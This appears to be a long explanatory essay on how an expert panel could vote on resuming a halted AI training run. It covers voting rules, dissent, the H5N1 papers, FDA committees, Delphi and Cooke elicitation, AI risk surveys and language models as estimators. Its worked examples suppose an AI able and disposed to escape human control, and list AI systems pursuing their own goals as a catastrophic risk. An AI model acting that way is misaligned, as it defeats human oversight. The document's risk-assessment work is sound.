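Requiring all nine votes before training resumes can go wrong, even though a commissioner who fears a catastrophe may think it safer. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), the economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer used a model of a jury to show how. Each juror in the model sees a private piece of evidence that may be misleading, and the jurors vote without talking to each other. If conviction must be unanimous, one juror's vote changes the outcome only when all the others have voted to convict. A juror whose evidence suggests innocence can reason that, in that case, the others must mostly have seen signs of guilt. It then makes sense for that juror to ignore their own evidence and vote guilty.

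Their model applies to the nine members if "resume" replaces "convict". Suppose that resuming is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, that both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and that each member's evidence is right 80% of the time. Under majority rule, the panel gets about 2% of cases wrong. Under a unanimity rule with honest voting, it approves only about one in two million unsafe runs but blocks 87% of safe ones. If members vote strategically under that rule, those whose evidence points to danger still vote to resume about three times out of four. The panel then approves 13% of unsafe runs and blocks 37% of safe ones, both much worse than under majority rule.

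In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey had groups of three and six people play versions of this game. When the rule was unanimity, many participants voted to convict against their own evidence, as the theory predicts. But unanimity did not produce the extra wrongful convictions that the theory predicts for the larger groups.

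Experts on a real panel would also talk before voting. If they all want the same thing, they can tell each other what they know, and most of the problem disappears. But members of an AI panel may not want the same thing. In that case a unanimity rule, like a consensus report, lets any one of them prolong the halt.

### What a count of votes hides

Suppose the nine members don't vote strategically, and each votes to resume if their estimate of the probability of catastrophe is below the risk ceiling. Their estimates are still 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%.

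| Risk ceiling | Votes to resume | Votes against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 5 | No |
| 3% | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| 15% | 7 | 2 | Yes |

No member changed an estimate between the first row and the last. A newspaper reporting the 7–2 vote would probably describe the experts as largely reassured, although five of the nine put the chance of mass death at 2% or more.

Under this rule, a majority vote compares the middle estimate with the ceiling. The middle estimate, the fifth-lowest, is 2%, so any ceiling above 2% gives a yes. How far the other estimates lie from the middle has no effect. If the most worried member's estimate rose from 40% to 99%, or the least worried member's fell from 0.01% to one in a billion, the count would stay the same. This prevents one member with an extreme estimate from deciding the matter, but it also discards that member's warning if it is right.

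A supermajority rule makes a different member's estimate decisive. If resuming training takes six votes of nine, the sixth-lowest estimate, 5%, must be under the ceiling. With seven votes the decisive estimate is 10%, and with unanimity it is 40%. It matters just as much which side needs the supermajority. If training resumes unless six members vote to continue the halt, four votes are enough to restart it, and the fourth-lowest estimate, 0.5%, is decisive. A lawyer drafting the voting rule can therefore change the acceptable level of risk by a factor of ten or more without specifying a probability.

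In practice, members would probably also set their own ceilings on acceptable risk. A member who puts the risk at 0.5% but would tolerate no more than 0.1% votes against resuming. A member who puts it at 10% but thinks the benefits of advanced AI justify a 20% risk votes in favour. Readers who see only the vote count couldn't tell that the member who voted to resume had the higher risk estimate. Members can easily fix this by publishing their estimates and ceilings next to their votes.

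### Voting on the reasons or on the conclusion

Panels often split a hard question into parts. Suppose three experts must say whether a model is dangerous, and they agree that it is dangerous only if it can escape human control and is disposed to do so.

| Member | Capable of escaping control? | Disposed to do so? | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
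| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three members hold that the model can escape, two hold that it would, and two hold that it isn't dangerous. These majority views are inconsistent even though each member's own views are consistent, a problem philosophers call the discursive dilemma. Changing the voting rule cannot fully remove it. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no procedure can accept every consistent set of individual opinions, give all members equal weight, treat all propositions alike, and still always produce complete and consistent collective judgments.

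A panel can avoid this inconsistency by voting on only some of the propositions. It will find the model dangerous if it votes on the two parts and derives the conclusion, but not if it votes directly on the conclusion. Voting on the parts gives the panel a coherent set of reasons to publish, but can produce a verdict that most members reject. Voting on the conclusion respects what most members believe, but leaves no majority behind any particular reason for the verdict. There are good arguments for both methods. The panel should choose one before anybody knows how the members lean, so that the chair can't determine the verdict by choosing which question to put to a vote.

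The dilemma gets worse with probabilities, because it can arise even when all the members agree. Suppose all three think it 60% likely that the model can escape, and 60% likely that it would try if it could. Asked whether each part is more likely than not, they unanimously vote yes both times. But each of them puts the probability of both at 36%, so they unanimously vote no on the conclusion. The contradiction comes entirely from turning probabilities into votes. "More likely than not" is also a strange standard for a catastrophe that might kill a tenth of humanity, since a 36% chance would be far higher than almost anyone would accept.

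A panel should publish the majority's reasons as well as its dissents. Members B and C, for example, outvote A for opposite reasons. If both explain their votes in writing, the commissioner learns that the reassuring verdict depends on two arguments, and that two of the three members reject each one.

### The bird flu votes

In 2011, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) faced a question much like the one about the training run. Two laboratories had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. More than half of the few people known to have caught H5N1 had died, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research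 Using Pathogens*. Officials asked the board whether *Science* and *Nature* should publish the results. The board had no legal power over the journals.

In December 2011, it unanimously recommended that neither paper be published in full. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, its main reason was that the benefits for medicine and for monitoring wild birds did not justify the risk of helping someone build a weapon. It wanted the journals to leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. The government accepted the recommendation, and both journals held the papers back.

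The board reversed itself about three months later. The World Health Organization had meanwhile convened a group that saw new data and favoured full publication. Anthony Fauci, who directed the US institute that had sponsored both projects, then asked the board to reconsider, according to MDedge's *Controversy over H5N1 flu continues*. The board examined revised manuscripts when it met on 29 and 30 March 2012. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12–6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further review and revision.

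Between the votes, the members had received clarifications in the manuscripts, unpublished epidemiological data and security information, according to a statement from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Their options had also changed. Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reported that officials had in effect ruled out publishing a redacted version and giving the full details only to vetted experts. Members who still preferred redaction had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The 12 votes in favour therefore don't show that 12 people had come to think full publication was best.

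Michael Osterholm, one of the six, argued against the decision in a leaked letter to the NIH. According to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*, he alleged that officials had picked the agenda and speakers to get a reversal. (Osterholm directs CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.) He also argued that dropping redaction only postponed the problem, because Fouchier had already found another mutation that let the virus spread between mammals, and a paper on it would raise the same questions. The NIH denied steering the board, according to CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012), which also misreported the 12-to-six vote as 18 to six.

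The charge of bias is hard to judge from outside, because officials who thought the evidence had changed would also have invited people to present the new evidence. Osterholm's point about the next paper is easier to assess. It was a good point about a foreseeable consequence that a yes-or-no vote on one manuscript left out. Publishing a signed dissent with the vote would have put his point before the government and the press two weeks earlier, without the air of scandal that a leak creates.

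Both papers appeared in 2012, but the argument continued. Ehrlich wrote in *H5N1* (2014) that there was still no consensus on how to oversee research that could be misused. In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for certain experiments that might make flu viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more dangerous. The pause lasted until December 2017. The vote settled what happened to two manuscripts but did not resolve the underlying disagreement about risk. An AI panel that votes 5–4 on one training run should expect the same disagreement to return, because the next developer will apply within months.

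### What regulators and central banks do with a split vote

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has for decades asked outside advisory committees to vote on questions about drugs, but their votes do not bind it. Committee members vote simultaneously so that nobody can follow a respected colleague, then state their votes and reasons for the public record. Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross (2019) found that the FDA departed from about 22% of its committees' recommendations on drugs, devices and other products at meetings from 2008 to 2015.

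In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs* (2023), Caroline Daval and colleagues found that from 2010 to 2021 the FDA approved 97% of the new drugs that committees had voted for and about a third of those they had voted against. A "no" from these committees is thus closer to a strong caution than to a veto. Anyone who commissions an AI panel and wants its "no" to be final would have to write that into the rules beforehand.

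Overriding a panel can lead its members to resign, as happened in the best-known case. In November 2020, an FDA committee considered aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease whose two main trials had conflicting results. Ten of the eleven voting members said that it was not reasonable to treat the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021. It used a faster route to approval, based on the drug's effect on plaques in the brain, and had not asked the committee to consider that route. As with the flu papers, officials decided a different question from the one the experts had voted on. Three committee members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues.

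Central banks offer better evidence that minority votes carry information. The Bank of England publishes how each of the nine members of its Monetary Policy Committee votes on the UK's main interest rate. In *Is the MPC's Voting Record Informative about Future UK Monetary Policy?* (2004), Petra Gerlach-Kristen averaged the rates that members had voted for and subtracted the rate that the committee set. This difference helped predict the next changes in the rate, even after allowing for what financial markets already expected.

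In June 2007, for example, the committee voted 5–4 to hold the rate at 5.5%. The four in the minority, including the governor, Mervyn King, wanted 5.75%, so the average vote was about 0.11 percentage points above the chosen rate, which pointed to a rise. In July, the committee voted 6–3 to raise the rate to 5.75%. Someone who saw the June decision but not the votes would have missed how close the committee was to raising the rate.

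This is good evidence that dissents help outsiders predict where a committee is heading, but it doesn't show that dissenters understand the economy better than the majority. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because the bank's committee returns to the same question several times a year. A minority can win the argument later, and the bank can correct a mistake by moving rates a quarter of a point. By the time a panel that approved a training run meets again, the model may exist and someone may have stolen a copy. The developer's offer to pause for outside tests helps, because if the panel votes again at each pause, a dissent written at the first vote can serve the same purpose as a minority vote in June 2007.

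### Does publishing dissent inform people or weaken their trust?

Experiments on group decisions suggest that disagreement improves verdicts if it comes out early enough. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked groups of three to choose the best of several job candidates. They gave each member only part of the information, and the best candidate stood out only when the members combined what they knew. Groups that started out divided found the best candidate more often than groups that started out in agreement, even when none of their members had favoured that candidate at first. The divided groups also discussed the information more thoroughly.

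That experiment studied disagreement within the group before it reached a decision. A dissent published afterwards can improve the decision only indirectly, if the majority takes an objection more seriously because it knows the objection will be published. This seems likely, but the experiment did not test it.

Evidence on public trust mostly favours unanimity. In *Courting the Public* (2009), James Zink, James Spriggs and John Scott described court rulings to participants and varied the size of the majority. People were more willing to accept unanimous rulings, even ones they disagreed with. In *Perceptions of Scientific Dissent Undermine Public Support for Environmental Policy* (2014), Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen told Americans about different levels of agreement among scientists and found that even modest dissent reduced support for acting. This should worry anyone who wants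 the public to obey a panel's verdict, and it also gives companies a reason to cultivate dissenters.

Other studies found that candour damages trust less than officials fear. When Jakob Jensen (2008) had students read news reports about cancer research, they trusted the scientists more if the scientists pointed out the limitations of their own work. The same caveats did not help when they came from outside researchers. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested ways of reporting uncertainty about facts such as unemployment figures. Giving a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, and less than a vague statement that the true figure might be higher or lower. These results are a reason for an AI panel to print the dissents in its own report, with numbers, rather than leave the dissenters to give interviews.

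Lower trust is also sometimes the correct response. People should be less confident in a verdict to resume if five of nine experts favour it than if all nine do, and a panel that conceals the split gets more trust than it deserves. Concealment would also be unlikely to work in AI, because prominent researchers have been giving newspapers their estimates of the risk for years. Readers who already know that experts disagree would probably find apparent unanimity suspicious. The case for publishing dissents is therefore stronger here than in a field where the public expects agreement, though nobody seems to have tested this with a panel on AI.

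A dissent is more useful to the commissioner if it says what, if anything, would lower the member's estimate. With a ceiling of 3%, the example panel votes 5–4 to resume, and the dissenters are the members at 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. If all four write only that the risk is too high, the commissioner learns nothing beyond the count. Suppose instead that the member at 5% attributes half of that risk to doubts about whether the outside evaluators could stop a run in time, and writes that a successful drill would lower the estimate to 2.5%. Suppose also that the member at 40% writes that no available test would make a difference. The commissioner then knows that a successful drill could change the vote to 6–3, but that no available test would make it unanimous.

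## Structured expert elicitation

A dissenter who names the test that would lower an estimate of 5% helps the commissioner, but dissenters may choose not to name one. Structured elicitation requires every member to give an estimate and the reasons for it privately, before the group discusses anything. Engineers have long used it to assess accidents that are too rare to estimate from past records. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes a 1990 assessment of five US nuclear plants, for which several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years.

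### Writing the question

A question for experts has to specify the harm, the period and the conditions. The nine panel members have specified all three for the case where training resumes on the developer's terms.

Members also need to estimate the risk of the same harm over the same ten years if the halt stays in force. The harm could still happen, because powerful systems already exist and somebody might train a dangerous one in secret. A member who puts the risk at 10% with the run and 9% without it has a weaker reason to vote no than a member who answers 5% and 0.5%, even though the first member's estimate of the risk with the run is twice as high.

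In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) first estimate the risk with little or no use of AI, and then estimate how much AI adds. They calculate risk by multiplying how often somebody or something sets off a chain of events, the probability that the chain runs to its end, and the harm if it does. Experts can estimate each step of the chain separately, and tests or past incidents can inform some of these estimates.

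Splitting the question also shows where people disagree. Suppose the panel asks the member at 10% and one of the members at 0.1% about each of three steps, assuming the previous steps have happened.

| Step | Member at 0.1% | Member at 10% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within ten years, an AI system is able to kill a tenth of humanity | 50% | 80% | 1.6 |
| The system, or somebody using it, tries | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |
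| Defences fail to stop it | 1% | 25% | 25 |
| All three | 0.1% | 10% | 100 |

Their final estimates are two orders of magnitude apart, but they nearly agree on the first two steps. The commissioner would learn more from an exercise that tests the defences than from another debate about what AI will be able to do.

The assumption about previous steps can change the answer greatly. Four steps at 10% each give 0.01%, but a system that has managed the first step is probably capable enough to manage the other three. If those three have a 50% chance each, the answer is 1.25%, which is 125 times as high. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, and found that most current risk models assume independence, which is rarely justified. Modelling every dependency quickly becomes impractical as factors are added, because five factors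 form 10 pairs and ten form 45. They see this as a good reason to use few factors.

Some participants in that workshop also thought that many current models give something like a lower bound on risk, because experts estimate only the scenarios that somebody thought to list. A lower bound is good enough for comparing two safeguards, but a panel can't use it to show that the risk is below a ceiling. The nine members could partly fix this by adding a row for catastrophes that happen in a way nobody has described, though their answers for that row would be little more than guesses.

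### A ransomware attack in pieces

The most detailed application to AI so far concerns cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, each with four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The paper splits the probability of success into probabilities for individual tactics, such as getting into a network and running malicious code there, which it takes from a public catalogue. An attack succeeds only if every necessary tactic works, so the model multiplies these probabilities, each conditional on the previous tactic working.

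The team consulted human experts on one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The experts estimated how each factor in the model would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular task from a security benchmark, a standard set of test problems. The team used five tasks of increasing difficulty for each benchmark. With ten factors, each expert made 50 estimates per round and gave a range and reasons for each. To reduce the work, the team left out steps that attackers complete at least 85% of the time without AI.

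The experts disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities. Their estimates of the number of attackers and the damage per attack varied widely, and varied more as the tasks got harder. Their estimates of success probabilities were closer together, and their spread stayed about the same as the tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues point out that this difference could arise simply because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. But estimates of very small probabilities can also differ by orders of magnitude. An expert who thinks a catastrophe unlikely can write 1%, 0.01% or 0.0001%, so a panel on catastrophic risk should expect disagreements more like those about the number of attackers.

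Some answers were probably mistakes. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline without AI, and another gave the same estimate for every task, from the easiest to the hardest. With only nine experts, a couple of such mistakes can noticeably change the result, so an analyst should ask the experts about such answers before the second round. The combined estimate of total risk also had a long upper tail, with a mean above the 75th percentile. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now. They published the figures so that other experts could say which ones they reject.

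### Delphi

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. A facilitator sends the experts the question and some background material, and each expert replies alone with an estimate and reasons. The facilitator then sends everyone a summary of the answers, including the arguments for the highest and lowest estimates, without saying who gave them. The experts revise their estimates or keep them. The process repeats for a planned number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. Because the experts don't know whose estimate is whose, a famous professor has less influence and people can change their minds without embarrassment.

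Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described an early trial in *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (1963). Seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American arms production by a set amount. Their first answers ran from 50 to 5,000. By the end, the highest estimate was about twice the lowest.

This looks like what the nine members need, but nobody could check whether the final answers were better than the first ones. People may converge because they have learned something, or because those with unusual views grow tired of defending them. A facilitator can get some idea of which happened by asking everyone who changes their answer to name the argument that persuaded them.

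Later groups have converged much less. Lorenz and Fritz report that a measure of the spread among the human experts fell from 0.73 to 0.55 between the two rounds of the ransomware study. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report that neither side in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament changed its views materially, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share the best arguments.

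Delphi is also slow. According to Lorenz and Fritz, three rounds usually take three to four months, long enough for a developer to release a new model while the experts are still discussing the old one.

### IDEA

The IDEA protocol is a version of Delphi in which the experts talk to each other. The name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate.

Each expert studies the question and privately gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. A facilitator then shows the group all the estimates and leads a discussion to bring out evidence and reveal where experts have interpreted the question differently. The experts don't have to agree. Afterwards, each makes a second private estimate, and an analyst combines these second estimates, often by taking a simple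 average.

Before combining the members' ranges, the analyst has to convert them to the same confidence level. Suppose one member's best guess is 4%, and they are 60% confident that the true value is between 2% and 8%. To get an 80% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, which gives about 1.3% to 9.3%.

This simple stretching fails for small probabilities. A member with a best guess of 0.5%, a lowest plausible value of 0.1% and 50% confidence would get a lower limit of −0.14%. Stretching the ratio instead of the distance gives about 0.04%, so a panel whose estimates span orders of magnitude should work with ratios from the start.

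The nine cybersecurity experts followed this protocol, and superforecasters led their online discussion. Murray and colleagues then checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's average, as one would expect if they took the others' disagreement as a sign that they might be wrong. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts were therefore nearly as confident when their guesses were far from the average as when they were close to it. They may still have been right, since the rest of the group could be wrong, but a commissioner should not take a narrow range as a sign of knowledge.

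### Cooke's classical model

A simple average gives an overconfident expert as much influence as everyone else. In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), the American mathematician Roger Cooke set out an alternative that gives more weight to experts who do better on test questions. Bamber and colleagues used his procedure for their estimates of ice loss.

The test questions come from the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For example, the analyst could ask an AI panel what score an unreleased model got on a safety test, or how many security breaches a company recorded last year. For each question, the expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

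These values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert's percentages mean what they should, the truth will fall in the four bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares p₁ to p₄, and call the shares in the expert's actual answers to N questions s₁ to s₄. The analyst calculates

D = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ), summed over the four bins,

where an empty bin contributes nothing. D is zero if the shares match perfectly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. To find it, the analyst compares 2ND with a standard statistical distribution, the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near one is good. A score near zero means that bad luck is a very poor explanation of the expert's record.

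Calibration alone would reward experts who give ranges too wide to be useful, so Cooke added an information score. It measures how concentrated an expert's answers are compared with an even spread over all plausible values. Halving the width of an expert's ranges raises this score by roughly 0.6.

The analyst multiplies each expert's two scores, gives zero weight to anyone whose calibration is below a cutoff, and scales the remaining weights to add up to 100%. The example below uses a cutoff of 0.05 and three invented experts who have each answered ten test questions.

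| Expert | True answers in each bin | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 42% |
| B | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 0.47 | 58% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.5 | 0.005 | 0% |

C gave the narrowest ranges, but the true value fell outside them six times out of ten, when it should have been about once. A was the best calibrated, but B gets more weight than A because B's ranges were much more informative and only somewhat less reliable.

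Early evaluations of the method were too generous, because analysts scored the weights on the same questions they had used to set them. In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), Abigail Colson and Cooke reanalysed 33 studies. They set the weights using 80% of the test questions and scored the combined answers on the other 20%, repeating this for the different ways of dividing the questions. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, on a score that multiplies calibration by information. If the two were equally good, the chance of a result this lopsided would be about one in a thousand.

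Cooke was evaluating his own method, but this is still good evidence that the test questions identify real differences between experts. The gain came from narrower ranges, however. On the questions held back, the combinations weighted by test performance were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but somewhat less well calibrated. A panel worried about an unlikely catastrophe has more reason to hesitate over that trade-off than a planner choosing the height of a sea wall.

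There are also no past AI catastrophes to write test questions about. Ten questions are enough to identify someone like C, but they cannot show whether an expert's 0.01% should have been 1%. Events with a 0.1% probability happen about once in a thousand cases, so testing estimates that small would take thousands of questions. The nine members could use performance weights to identify who is overconfident about next year's models. If they applied those weights to estimates of catastrophe, they would be assuming that experts who are reliable about next year's models are also reliable about events unlike any they have been tested on.

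### What 272 experts estimated

Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts in 37 countries for a large Delphi study. Each expert had at least two years' experience in a relevant role or had made at least three substantial research contributions on AI risk and governance. The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November, the experts saw how everyone had answered, read anonymous comments and could revise their own ratings. Of those recruited, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

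The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to environmental harm and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause in the five years to 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or damage to rights or institutions on the scale of a global collapse of democracy.

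They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations continue what they already do and add no further measures against AI risks. In the other, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce those risks. The table shows the mean probability of catastrophic harm for the five risks the experts rated most severe overall.

| Risk | Business as usual (95% confidence interval) | With pragmatic measures |
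|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% probability of catastrophic harm. Pragmatic measures lowered the severity of every risk, but five stayed above 10%, including environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%), and none fell below 5%. For AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, the probability fell by eight percentage points to 9%. Adding these figures up would not give a valid total, because the same disaster could count under several risks.

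These figures are far higher than LEAP's median estimates for 2030, and much of the gap comes from the difference in definitions. A loss of $100 billion is far less extreme than the deaths of a tenth of humanity. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The nine panel members therefore can't use the 21.5% as evidence about their own question.

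The experts disagreed most, and sharply, about how likely catastrophe was, although their median scores for expected harm clustered around the middle level, "substantial". The disagreement was wider for risks without historical precedents, such as dangerous capabilities and concentration of power, than for risks with some historical record, such as cybercrime. Their comments on AI systems with goals of their own help explain the disagreement. Some experts thought disaster unlikely but potentially very fast, while others denied that such systems have goals at all.

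The experts found it easier to agree about who was exposed. Saeri and colleagues asked them how vulnerable seven groups, such as AI developers and users, were to each risk. Their demanding test for consensus required, among other things, that 90% of ratings fall within one point of the median. Of the combinations of group and risk with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", 81% met the test, compared with only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

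Saeri and colleagues conclude that Delphi exposed the disagreements about catastrophe without resolving them, and they suggest adversarial collaboration as a possible next step. Rounds of feedback can clear up a misread definition or bring a neglected argument to everyone's attention, but they can't supply a missing base rate. The survey may also have discouraged experts from changing their minds. To save effort, the team filled in each expert's earlier answers in the later rounds, which made keeping an estimate easier than revising it.

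The sample could have pushed the estimates up. The team accepted people who nominated themselves or whom colleagues had suggested, and 163 of the 826 experts whose invitations it could track completed the survey. People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer three rounds of questions about its dangers. Participants also rated the risks they specialised in, which may be the ones that worry them most. And because the headline figures are means, a few very high answers can raise them well above the typical answer.

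The team acknowledges problems with its severity scale. The scale treats a million deaths, a $100 billion loss and permanent authoritarian rule as the same level of harm, although an expert might consider permanent authoritarian rule closer to 100 million deaths. Two people who gave the same answer may therefore have imagined very different disasters. The scale also has no level for a financial loss between $10 billion and $100 billion.

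Finally, the team chose the experts for their knowledge of AI risks rather than for a record of accurate forecasts. The team warns that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. This difference alone does not show that the specialists are wrong.

### Does a good record show who is right?

A commissioner with nine estimates might ask which members have forecast well before. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this idea on the 169 participants in its 2022 tournament. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (September 2025) scores them on 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025.

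Both groups underestimated AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, they gave these probabilities to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
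| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

An earlier experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had similar results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how he tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress. By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters still guessed too low.

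The experts were not more accurate overall, however. On the tournament's climate questions, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. The experts' forecast for carbon dioxide removal from the air was almost twice the superforecasters', and both were far above the real amount. In all these examples, the experts expected technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

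Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Individual forecasters did much better than educated members of the public, but they did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or continuing the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat continuing the current trend.

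Participants' accuracy on these short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risks. A commissioner who chose panel members for their short-run accuracy would therefore have no particular reason to expect higher or lower estimates of catastrophe from them.

The superforecasters' errors on AI should count against their judgments in the first row of the three-step table, which concerns what AI will be able to do, but they do little to discredit their low estimates of the danger. Both groups already expected powerful AI by 2100, so most of their disagreement about extinction must have been about what such systems would do and how well people would respond, and the benchmark questions tested neither.

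The panel can learn little so far from the absence of a catastrophe. If the member at 40% spreads that risk evenly over the ten years, their estimate implies about an 86% chance of getting through the first three years safely, compared with nearly 100% for the member at 0.01%. Three years without a catastrophe would favour the lower estimate by odds of less than 1.2 to 1. The odds would be even closer to 1 to 1 if the member at 40% expects most of the danger near the end of the decade.

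More evidence will come slowly, as the next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute also plans to identify the most accurate members of LEAP and look at what they believe about other topics. The institute reports that in spring 2026 it repeated a question from LEAP's first survey for the first time. Repeating questions can eventually show who changes their mind when the evidence changes, which may be a better guide than a few early scores.

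### Language models as panellists

Consulting experts is expensive and slow, so several teams have tried replacing them with large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Lorenz and Fritz ran a full Delphi procedure this way. They gave one model five personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and had each estimate a quantity and explain its reasoning. Another copy of the model, acting as mediator, summarised the answers for the next round.

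Nobody knows the true probability of a future attack, so the researchers first tested the models on a question with a known answer. They hid one AI system's score on a security benchmark and asked the models to estimate it from the other systems' scores. The two leading models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, missed by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for the mean of the other scores. This advantage largely disappeared when the researchers removed the names of the AI systems and benchmarks, so the models were evidently using prior information about the systems. Newer models have since replaced both and might do better.

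The models' ranges were less reliable than their best guesses. Depending on the benchmark, the ranges contained the true score between 39% and 80% of the time. The personas also added little variety. In a rerun of the ransomware study, two personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round and only 0.5 after seeing the summary. The same persona on two different models still differed by 4.4 points. Five personas on one model are therefore closer to one expert than to five, so their agreement should not increase confidence in an estimate.

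The models' estimates were closer to those of human panels for probabilities than for open-ended quantities. The ransomware team had also tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. On average, its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts', but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Multiplying these estimates together produced a much lower estimate of total risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. In the rerun by Lorenz and Fritz, Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than the humans did of the increase in the number of attackers and attempts when the AI was most capable, while GPT-5.1's estimates stayed closer to theirs. A commissioner could therefore raise or lower the risk estimate by choosing a different model.

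Human panels are also an imperfect standard. Lorenz and Fritz compared two groups of experts who had answered the same questions about malware in an earlier study. The two groups' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one group's by only 5 points. The model looks good in this comparison partly because the two groups disagreed so much.

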